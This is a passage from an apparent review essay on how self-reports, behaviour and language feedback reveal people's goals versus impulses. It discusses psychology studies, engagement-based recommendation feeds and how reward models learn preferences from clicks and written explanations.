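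Arguing for a false answer may make it last, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Taya's participants also wrote down reasons for preferring the swapped faces. Perhaps people keep using an argument about schools but have no further use for an opinion about a stranger's face.

These experiments measure stability, and they show that asking about a preference can change it. Suppose a helper mistakenly tells the donut buyer, "Last week you said you preferred apples," and asks why. The buyer may mention vitamins and then choose an apple. Their answer is poor evidence that they wanted apples before the helper spoke, though the apple isn't necessarily the wrong choice.

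People can also disown an outcome they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected the face they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action, and this too changed their later preferences. So when someone says "I didn't choose that", an observer can't assume they wanted something else.

### Hungry answers and full answers

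Even without false feedback, people's answers depend on their state when asked. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested this in *Predicting Hunger* (1998) with about 200 office workers in Amsterdam. The workers chose a snack to receive in a week, from options that included apples, bananas, chocolate bars and potato chips. Some chose right after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. Read and van Leeuwen also told them at which of those two times the snack would arrive. The table shows how many picked an unhealthy snack.

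| | Snack arrives when they will be hungry | Snack arrives when they will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose while full | 56% | 26% |

The workers did allow for their future hunger. Among those who were full when they chose, 26% wanted an unhealthy snack for after lunch and 56% wanted one for the late afternoon. But hungry workers choosing for the same late afternoon picked an unhealthy snack 78% of the time. So full workers made only a little more than half of the adjustment:

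(56 − 26) / (78 − 26) = 30 / 52 ≈ 58%

When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let the workers choose again, and many who had asked for fruit switched to something unhealthy. The hungry workers' earlier choices better predicted what people would take with the snacks in front of them. Likewise, a donut buyer asked while hungry may predict tonight's purchase more accurately than one who has just had lunch. But if that purchase is an impulse, as it may be, the more accurate prediction is no better a guide to the buyer's goals.

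Sexual arousal has a similar effect. In *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein asked 35 male students how they would behave in sexual situations. Some answered in an ordinary state and others while aroused. One question asked how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to always use a condom with a partner whose sexual history they didn't know. The average answer was 88 in the ordinary state and 69 among the aroused students. Nobody checked what the students later did, so the study shows that their predictions depended on their state but not which predictions were accurate.

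Michael Sayette and colleagues (2008) asked smokers to predict how much money they would want for delaying a cigarette during a later session, when they would be craving one. Smokers who weren't craving a cigarette when they predicted named less than they turned out to want, while those already craving one didn't underestimate the amount. Like the savers in the Philippines who set their penalties too low, a calm donut buyer may underestimate the craving. A helper could therefore reasonably trust the buyer's account of the goal and still choose a stronger restriction than the buyer asks for.

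### The order of the questions and the person asking

In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from other countries come in and send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether Communist countries should let American reporters do the same, 73% said yes.

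Someone whose answers depend on the order of the questions isn't giving a stable report, but at least one of the answers may still deserve some authority. The earlier question reminded people of fairness, and many apparently wanted to treat both sides alike once they thought of it. They resemble Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, who changed their lottery choices after seeing that they broke a rule they had selected. But an earlier question can also just draw attention to something. If an interviewer asks the donut buyer about diabetes before asking about donuts, we can't tell from the answer alone whether the buyer has remembered a reason they care about or is briefly frightened.

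Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled studies of question order in 2005 and found that it usually had only a small effect on how satisfied people said they were with their lives. In one of the best-known examples, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz (1988) found a much larger effect when they asked students about their happiness and their dating. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of about 0.66 when the dating question came first. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.)

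People also adjust their answers to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau (2008) measured it by asking University of Maryland graduates about things the university had on record, such as poor grades. Graduates admitted more, and answered more accurately, on a web form than to a telephone interviewer. This partly supports the assumption behind the donut buyer's anonymous food diary, that people stop performing when nobody is watching. But some graduates misreported their grades even online, which fits Byrnes's suggestion that people perform for an imagined audience.

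Reports about food have the same problem. James Hebert and colleagues (1995) compared people's recollections of what they had eaten over a week with interviews about single days. In the weekly recollections, people who scored fairly high on a test of their wish for approval left out about 450 more calories a day than people who scored fairly low.

In both studies, the bias affects how accurately people report their past. A donut buyer who hides two donuts a day misdescribes their behavior, but not necessarily their goal.

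### Forecasting one's own film ratings

The experiments so far make self-reports look unreliable, but most of them used deception, identical products or strong appetites. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) tested a more ordinary kind of self-knowledge, using data from MovieLens, a noncommercial site where members rate films and get recommendations. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens showed members a film on its homepage and asked whether they had seen it. If they hadn't, it asked how many stars they expected to give the film.

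Chen and colleagues found 551 forecasts by 277 members who went on to rate the film at least a day later. They compared these forecasts with the site's own predictions and with those of three models they built. One model, matrix factorization, describes each member and each film with a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. Another uses the member's ratings of similar films. The third combines all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member. The models learned from up to 33 million ratings and also used all the member's ratings from before the forecast.

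| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar-films model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The members' forecasts also contained information that the machines lacked. When Chen and colleagues added the member's forecast to the combined model, its mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, fell by about a quarter:

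(0.921 − 0.685) / 0.921 ≈ 26%

The members' advantage was smaller when the task was to predict which of two films the same member would rate higher. The last column of the table shows how often each source was right; guessing would be right half the time. Members clearly did better than MovieLens, but their lead over the trained models was small enough to be due to chance. This comparison is less precise because only 77 members had rated two films differently.

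A member may know that a trailer bored them or that a friend with similar taste loved the film, but their past ratings don't contain this information. Members' advantage over matrix factorization was larger for films that few people had rated. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing a member's current forecast with their earlier forecasts about other films, but these added nothing detectable. To predict whether the buyer will enjoy a new maple donut, a helper should therefore probably ask about that donut rather than rely on what the buyer once expected of a chocolate one.

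Members' answers were fairly stable too. When members forecast the same film twice, at least 30 days apart, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.80. When they rated the same film twice, usually years apart, the ratings had a correlation of 0.86.

Members may have given a film four stars because they remembered predicting four. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month, and typically about four years, earlier. These forecasts couldn't have influenced the ratings, but still correlated with them at 0.67. The machines' forecasts did at least as well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73. The films were mostly popular and the members had rated a great many films, so the machines had plenty of data. Some members may also have half remembered the film.

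Asking members for forecasts produced little usable data. They ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and only about 2% of the 26,020 forecasts they made led to a rating that the researchers could use. Members were also much more likely to watch and rate films they expected to like. They rated 10.2% of the films they had forecast at five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had forecast at one. When Chen and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this, members still did better than the machines. But reweighting can't correct for differences that the site didn't record, and people who answer such prompts may know their own taste unusually well.

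This study measured accuracy by comparing forecasts with later self-reports. A member who likes to think they love serious documentaries might forecast five stars for one, sit through it restlessly and still give it five stars. The forecast would count as perfectly accurate, even though the same wish to seem serious produced both ratings. Members also gave both answers at a screen, probably in much the same calm state, so the study didn't test what Read and van Leeuwen tested.

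Even if every rating measured enjoyment exactly, we still wouldn't know which desires are goals. Suppose the donut buyer predicts that tonight's donut will deserve four and a half stars, eats it and gives it four and a half. This shows that they know how much they enjoy donuts, but not that donuts are their goal. Their complaint was that they would rather not want donuts, even though they enjoy them, and a star rating doesn't measure that preference.

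## What online platforms learn from asking users as well as watching them

Online platforms have far more data on what people do than on what they want. A video app can record every second someone watches, but it asks only a few users whether they were glad to spend the time. Some companies use both kinds of data. According to Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), the company ranks content using some predictions based on behavior and others based on users' survey answers.

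### How longer use can mean lower value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform that relies on users' behavior can harm them even if its only aim is to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

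Their model divides a user into two systems. An impulsive system reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, a reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The model has four quantities:

- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive system, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness."
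- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, the user watches items they want, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, they have had enough but remain hooked for another p/(1 − p) items, which give them nothing and cost W each. The average length and value of a session are therefore:

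Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Chance that an item hooks the user | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
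| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19, if they came | −4, so they stay away |

A platform that raised p step by step would see sessions get longer until the user suddenly quit. Sessions are longest just before that point, when p is 5/6 and the user watches 15 items on average but gains nothing overall.

Longer sessions can also be a sign of better content. If the platform left p at 0 but found videos that kept the reflective system interested for 14 items instead of 10, a session would be worth 7. Sessions would average the same length as when p is 0.8 and a session is worth only 1, so the platform couldn't tell the two cases apart by measuring length.

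Engagement (clicks, viewing time and similar behavior) can be a misleading measure of how much users benefit, even when nobody is hooked. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching for an hour when one short video would have solved their problem. Moreishness is also not always bad. If funnier videos are both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable, adding some of them can make the user better off, up to a point.

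Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective system's preferences are the user's goals, as Allcott and colleagues did when they defined temptation in their study of phone limits. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users can predict what a session will be worth to them. The savers in the Philippines who set their penalties too low suggest that many people can't, and someone who underestimated p might keep opening an app that left them worse off.

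### What a platform could ask

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to spend on the platform and comparing the answer with how long they stay. In the third row of the table, the user wants 10 items and watches 14. The four unwanted items reveal how moreish the content is:

p = 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8

Minimizing unwanted use would be a mistake, because people who never open the app have none. If moreish videos are also more enjoyable, the best feed for the user may include a little unwanted use.

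A platform could also ask users how satisfied they were after each session, but comparing long sessions with short ones can be misleading. In the third row, the formulas imply that a 9-item session leaves the user slightly worse off on average (about −0.3), while a 30-item session is worth about 4.4, because someone who watches 30 items usually wanted most of them. The survey would find that very long sessions were the most satisfying, even though the user would be better off if the content were less moreish. The platform would learn more by changing the feed and seeing whether satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer.

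Design changes can also help platforms tell goals from impulses. A suggested break gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave, but makes little difference to someone who wants the next video. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These tests need only behavioral data, but they depend on an assumption about how breaks and autoplay affect people.

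### Which posts Twitter users wanted

Twitter, now called X, let users choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two among 806 American users in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter.

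The comparison with followed accounts matters because people who see angry posts may have chosen to follow angry people. The table shows the difference between the algorithm's posts and the time-ordered ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings usually vary.

| What people rated | Difference for the algorithm's posts |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see posts like this, all topics | +0.06 |
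| Wanting to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |

People wanted the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm slightly more overall, but they wanted its political posts less. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with its engagement feed, so a company that judged the feed only by time spent would have missed their dissatisfaction with the political posts.

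Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what each person said they wanted. They scored each post 1 for "yes," 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no," and took the ten highest-scoring posts out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and fewer partisan posts than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier.

The new feed was an improvement, but it showed readers fewer opposing views. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

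If clicks came from impulses and survey answers from considered goals, we might expect the answers to favor a fairer mix. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. But people can judge twenty posts in a row without much reflection, and dislike of an opponent could affect a quick "no" as easily as a click.

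Users could give only three possible answers, so many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of posts without political hostility rather than at random, hostility fell sharply and users didn't see more posts from their own side. But this rule adds a value the users hadn't stated.

The simulation also had few posts to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of them. People might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if more had been available. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study looked at each feed at only one point in time.

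### Why stated interests and news clicks differ

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts in a mock feed and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but hadn't engaged more with the high-quality sources while scrolling.

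The researchers wanted to interview people about this gap, so they excluded the four who didn't show one. The final sample of 20 therefore can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. The definition was also easy to meet, because it counted anyone who engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of content one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a single coin might mean only that the person liked all eight about equally.

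In the interviews, participants arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for a fictional person. They put more trustworthy sources near the top than a ranking by engagement did, and kept about as much political variety. This looks more encouraging than the Twitter result, but the researchers had chosen a politically mixed set of posts. Participants were also choosing for someone else, and people may recommend balanced news to others that they wouldn't want themselves.

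Four participants produced something closer to an engagement feed. Two did so deliberately, thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. Like someone who buys donuts thinking they are low-fat, these two failed to choose what they wanted because they had a false or missing belief, not because they acted on impulse.

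A larger study shows why agreement between stated interests and clicks needs to be compared with chance. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the interests that 698 readers had selected in a mobile news app with what they clicked on over six months. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. When Park paired readers' clicks with other readers' interests, the figure was still 62%. One category received 69% of all clicks in the app, so many readers would have matched by chance.

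Park also compared each reader's full list of interests with their three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, a reader who selects politics, science, health and sports but mostly clicks on politics, crime and weather has one shared category out of six in total, an overlap of about 0.17. The average overlap across readers was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when Park shuffled the interests among readers.

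However, this measure penalizes long lists. A reader who selected nine categories and clicked on only three of them would score 3/9, or 0.33, even though every click matched a stated interest. Many readers also made few clicks, with a median of only two among the third with the largest gaps. Among readers with at least ten clicks, the average overlap rose to 0.31.

Even a real mismatch in these data doesn't necessarily show impulse. About 65% of the clicks came from headline sections, so what people opened depended partly on what the app put there. Big news can also lead someone to read about a subject they don't usually follow. The app kept only each reader's current list of interests, so Park couldn't tell when they had last changed it. The click data also showed only that someone had opened an article, not whether they read it.

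### A feed that asks while people scroll

People might give better answers if a platform asked about their preferences while they were using it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested this with a browser extension for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. Users write down topics they want to see more of or avoid. If someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, the extension may suggest adding video games to their list of topics to avoid. It also asks whether borderline videos fit a topic, and uses the answers to revise its description of what the person wants.

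Compass then tries to change the feed. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match a wanted topic, it searches for suitable videos and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more like them. If that doesn't work, it inserts videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos that the user wants to avoid.

The trial lasted ten days and had 15 participants, who each took part in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a simpler version where they had to visit a separate page to change their preferences or ask for another adjustment to the feed.

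| | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed that matched wanted topics | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Average number of times a person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |

However, Compass helped form the preferences it was scored against. Its users added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed and made 73 of their 92 refinements there, often in response to its questions. A broader preference is easier to satisfy. For example, if someone who asked for science facts agrees to include history, every history video now counts as wanted. They may have discovered an interest or agreed just to keep scrolling.

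This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Compass feeds already matched people's preferences well early in the trial. A fairer test would mix videos from both groups' feeds and ask people which they wanted, without telling them where each video came from. The researchers could also have scored the feeds against preferences people wrote before using either version.

The evidence that people spent their time better is weaker. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but their higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent could be due to chance. There was also no clear difference in how much unwanted content people saw. Most of the preferences concerned topics, such as the history of the Beatles, rather than pace or compulsive use, so a user who asked for Beatles videos and stayed up too late watching them would still have scored well.

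### Feeds that accept written instructions

Several large platforms now let people describe what they want in ordinary language. Meta's app Threads introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026. Users post a public request for more or less of something, and the app adjusts their feed for three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta's examples concern passing interests, such as a live basketball game or a TV show the user hasn't watched yet.

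In June, Threads added a private version called "Your Algo." Users can make a request last for one, three or seven days, according to the Ukrainian report *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026). Private requests should be better evidence of what people want, since a public request for more poetry may be partly meant for followers to see.

YouTube has a text box labeled "Tell us in your own words." Android Authority reports that it is available to signed-in users in the United States who have their search and watch history turned on. YouTube describes the feature as experimental and English-only. By August 2026, users could create more than one custom feed this way, according to Hutchinson's *YouTube enables users to create multiple custom feeds* (2026). In November, the Indian news site Jagran covered a similar Facebook control in *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड*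 (2026).

Instagram's version relies more on lists of interests, which users can add to or remove from to change their recommendations. It opened to everyone in the United States for short videos in December 2025, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025). Instagram extended it to the main feed in June 2026.

The companies don't appear to have published data on whether people who use these controls see more of what they want or regret less of the time they spend. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes customizable feeds as a way for companies to increase engagement. If the companies judge the controls by engagement, they will face the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model again, because a feed that follows someone's instructions can still be hard to stop watching.

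The closest evidence on outcomes may come from the simpler version in the Compass trial, which also let people write down what they wanted. The seven users refined a preference only once between them, and one forgot the system existed. Requests that expire after a few days can't stay active long after someone loses interest, but people have to remember to renew them. Someone who let a request lapse might have changed their mind or forgotten to renew it.

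### When a gap shows impulse

Suppose a reader tells a news app that they want science but mostly clicks on celebrity gossip. The app could show them this mismatch and ask what they would like to change, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with lottery choices. If the reader says, "I forgot to add entertainment," their stated interests were incomplete and the clicks may reflect a goal.

The categories may also be too vague. Perhaps many of the "gossip" articles were about an actor's experimental cancer treatment, and the reader thinks of them as science. The app could check by asking about individual articles. People can answer specific questions well, as MovieLens members did when they predicted their own film ratings.

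The reader may also want different things at different times. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) separates stable preferences from situational ones, such as wanting light posts for fun but detailed, credible ones for work. Five researchers tried the system, which lets people group their interests by situation and switch between them. One recalled that a feed kept showing them posts about a niche interest in unrelated sessions after they had looked at it briefly. If our reader wants science at their desk and gossip on the train, the gap may disappear once the app separates the two.

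A flattering self-description is harder to detect, because the reader may believe it. A private restriction would help, as with the donut buyer's blocked bank card. For example, the platform could offer to replace most of the gossip with science for a month. But someone who only likes to think of themselves as a science reader might accept the offer to protect that self-image, and then skip the science.

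There is a strong case that a reader clicks on gossip out of impulse if they have seen their click history, still say they want science, accept science stories in place of gossip, and regret the gossip when it comes back, yet click on it again. The case is stronger if they also often stop reading when the app suggests a break.

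## How language feedback changes what a reward model can infer

Companies that build chatbots learn mostly from people's choices, as video platforms do. A person sees two replies to the same question and clicks on the one they prefer. The company uses many such clicks to train a reward model, a program that scores the chatbot's replies, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Writing a comment takes longer than clicking, but it lets people explain why they preferred a reply, or admit that they wish they hadn't preferred it.

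### What a reward model learns from a click

The usual reward model gives each reply a score, r, and predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, people should choose each half the time. A reply that scores 1 point higher should be chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the clicks as closely as possible.

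The formula treats mistakes as random. Someone who glances at two long replies may pick the friendlier one, even though they would have picked the other after checking the facts. If friendliness sways most people, their mistakes will consistently favor friendlier replies, and a reward model trained on their choices will score friendliness as something they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this objection to all "noisily rational" models, which don't account for systematic errors such as framing effects.

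We could write each score as r = g + i, where g is how well the reply serves the person's goals and i is how strongly it appeals to their impulses. Clicks are evidence only about the total, r. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships, a choice that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure.

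### Treating a sentence as evidence

As with the donut buyer's "I wish I hadn't," an observer can learn from any remark by asking how likely the person would be to make it if they had various goals. If u is the utterance and R is a possible reward function, then:

P(R | u, context) ∝ P(u | R, context) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," and the context includes who is listening and what they asked.

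Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general way to fill in the likelihood. They treat almost anything a person does to guide a robot, including switching it off, as a choice from a set of options. With language, the options are the sentences the person could have said, and each sentence is worth the average reward of the behavior that would satisfy it:

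P(u | R) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the behavior that fits u)

A larger β means the person picks the best option more reliably. When the options are two replies and β is 1, the formula becomes the one for clicks.

Suppose a shopping assistant can buy donuts, apples or nothing, and the donut buyer tells it, "No donuts." This suggests that the buyer wants apples, because someone who wanted nothing could have said, "Buy nothing." Let the outcome the buyer wants be worth 4 and the others 0, with β at 1. For a buyer who wants apples, "No donuts" is worth 2, averaged over apples and nothing, and "Buy nothing" is worth 0, so they say "No donuts" with a probability of 0.88. For a buyer who wants nothing, the values are 2 and 4, so they say it with a probability of 0.12. If the assistant started with even odds, it should now be 88% confident that the buyer wants apples.

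But the buyer could also have said, "Buy apples." Once the assistant includes that sentence among the options, someone who wants apples is no more likely to say "No donuts" than someone who wants nothing, and the odds return to even. The assistant heard the same words both times but changed its assumption about which other sentences the buyer had considered.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, measured how much such assumptions can matter. In their game, a learner steered a robot to collect colored shapes without knowing their values, and a teacher who knew the values sent messages. Teachers praised or criticized what the learner had done, said what it should have done, or described the shapes, as in "I think Yellow is bad."

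Sumers and colleagues then replaced the human learners with programs. One took messages literally and earned 34.7% of the highest possible score. Another added two assumptions about speakers, treating a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and lowering its estimate of the value of any feature the teacher hadn't mentioned. It earned 42.8%, close to the human learners' 44.3%, although the humans had the advantage of seeing their scores.

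The same assumptions could mislead a program outside the game. If the donut buyer says "more vegetables," they probably don't mean "less fruit." The teachers also knew exactly what each shape was worth and had no reason to hide it, so the game couldn't test what happens when people misunderstand their goals or want to look good.

The value of β is another assumption about the speaker. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating people's rationality can badly distort what a system learns, and recommends estimating β separately for each kind of feedback. But β appears only as a multiplier on the reward, so behavior alone can't distinguish a person who chooses carelessly from one who cares little about the outcome. A researcher can estimate β after telling people what to aim for, but the donut buyer has no assigned goal.

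### What people can say that they can't click

People can give reasons. de Font-Reaulx describes a woman named Miriam who gets a flu shot. A system that learned only from her behavior might conclude that she likes being vaccinated. If she says that she doesn't want the flu, the system can work out what the shot is worth to her. Suppose that having the flu would cost her 100 points and the shot cuts her risk from 10% to 4%:

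0.10 × 100 − 0.04 × 100 = 6 points

De Font-Reaulx points out that a utility function can record how much Miriam values the shot and how much she values being well, but not that she values the shot because she values being well. If she turned out to be immune already, the shot would be worth nothing to her, and a system that knew this reason could predict that she would skip it.

People can also state conditions, such as "Be blunt about my writing, but not this week." Conveying that by clicking on preferred replies would take many comparisons over many different weeks. People can also disown a desire, for example by saying they wish friendliness mattered less to them, which they can't convey by clicking on the friendlier reply.

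Finally, words can cover outcomes that nobody has tried. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even though they have probably never had the chance to show it. We infer this from other things the stranger values, such as their health, and a system that knew what the stranger values and why could make the same inference.

People may still give false reasons, like the shoppers who never suspected that the stockings' position had influenced their choice. What people say can also be ambiguous. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) mention a reader who says they enjoy articles about tennis, which could mean they follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve.

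### Language models that ask the questions

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 resolve such ambiguities by asking people questions. They assigned 388 participants different ways to explain their preferences about which articles to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph of instructions, while others spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions. GPT-4 then predicted their judgments of new cases.

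Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written instructions in all three areas, though the difference in the bread cases could be due to chance. People who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much as the others did, so there was no sign that the conversation had shifted their views.

One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk," then accepted one ending in ".edu." Li and colleagues count the later judgment as correct, which is reasonable because the participant had probably forgotten about universities. It would be less reasonable for the donut buyer, who has a general rule of "no donuts" but says yes to any particular donut. A method that scores predictions against people's judgments of particular cases will always favor those judgments over the rule.

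Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, gave more weight to considered answers. They asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then listed these on a "values card", which the person could edit.

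The card left out anything that mattered only as a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with a close friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the concern about quiet expresses a value. So the donut buyer's card might include having the energy to play with their children, but not whether the shop is on their way home. Like Watson's account of values, the card depends on people answering honestly and calmly.

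Klingefjord and colleagues also asked participants to read stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and to say whether that person had become wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases. One check would be to write a second story for each pair of values with the change reversed, and see how often people said the person had become wiser in both.

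About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. That is a kind of endorsement, but the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people sometimes accept a well-written statement that isn't quite theirs. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a chatbot on these values for later work.

### Reflecting before giving feedback

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested whether reflection makes a person's feedback more useful. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a blue agent was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples on a small grid with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent.

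Participants began by commenting on several varied examples. GPT-3.5 guessed which features they were using, suggested others, and asked them why each did or didn't matter. The system then chose the example it was least certain about and asked the participant to explain their view of it. To judge a new example, the language model read the whole conversation and estimated whether this person would call the agent's behavior respectful. The conversation served as the person's reward model, with no further training.

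A second study used the same method with nine people and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. In both studies, participants then labeled 50 scenarios, 20 of which the researchers kept for testing. The table shows how often each method matched a person's labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Method | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with reflection | 68% | 65% |
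| Language model, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from that person | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from every person | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, though the second was so small that its evidence is weak. The conversations used only four examples in the first study and six in the second, far fewer than the neural networks needed. With 30 labels, however, the networks did clearly better on the car dilemmas. People agreed enough about those for one person's labels to help predict another's, but they disagreed so much about respect that pooling their labels was useless.

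The conversations also changed what some people meant by respect. Several told interviewers that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider their definitions. Because participants labeled the test scenarios after these conversations, a model given those suggestions had an advantage over one that wasn't. The gain from reflection may therefore come partly from people adopting the system's suggestions and partly from people expressing their own ideas better.

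The labels were not very reflective either. Participants in the first study took about 14 minutes to label the 50 scenarios, or 16 seconds per scenario. In the second study, one participant said they had judged several of the harder cases by "first instinct" or "vibes." The studies therefore tested how well people's considered explanations predict their quick judgments. If someone's explanation expressed their goal and their label expressed an impulse, the test would have counted the label as right.

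### Written criteria and their weights

Developers increasingly write down what they want from a reply as a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Suppose a novelist wants comments on a chapter to name its main weakness, suggest a remedy and be kind. A blunt reply meets the first two criteria, while a warm but vague reply meets only the last. The table shows how both replies score under three ways of combining the criteria.

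| Rule | Blunt reply | Warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Kindness counts three times as much as each of the others | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |

The novelist's words are the same in every row. Researchers often choose the rule for combining criteria themselves. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) trains a system on criteria specific to each user, but gives them equal weight in an average. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) counts a reply as a success only if it meets all of the user's criteria.

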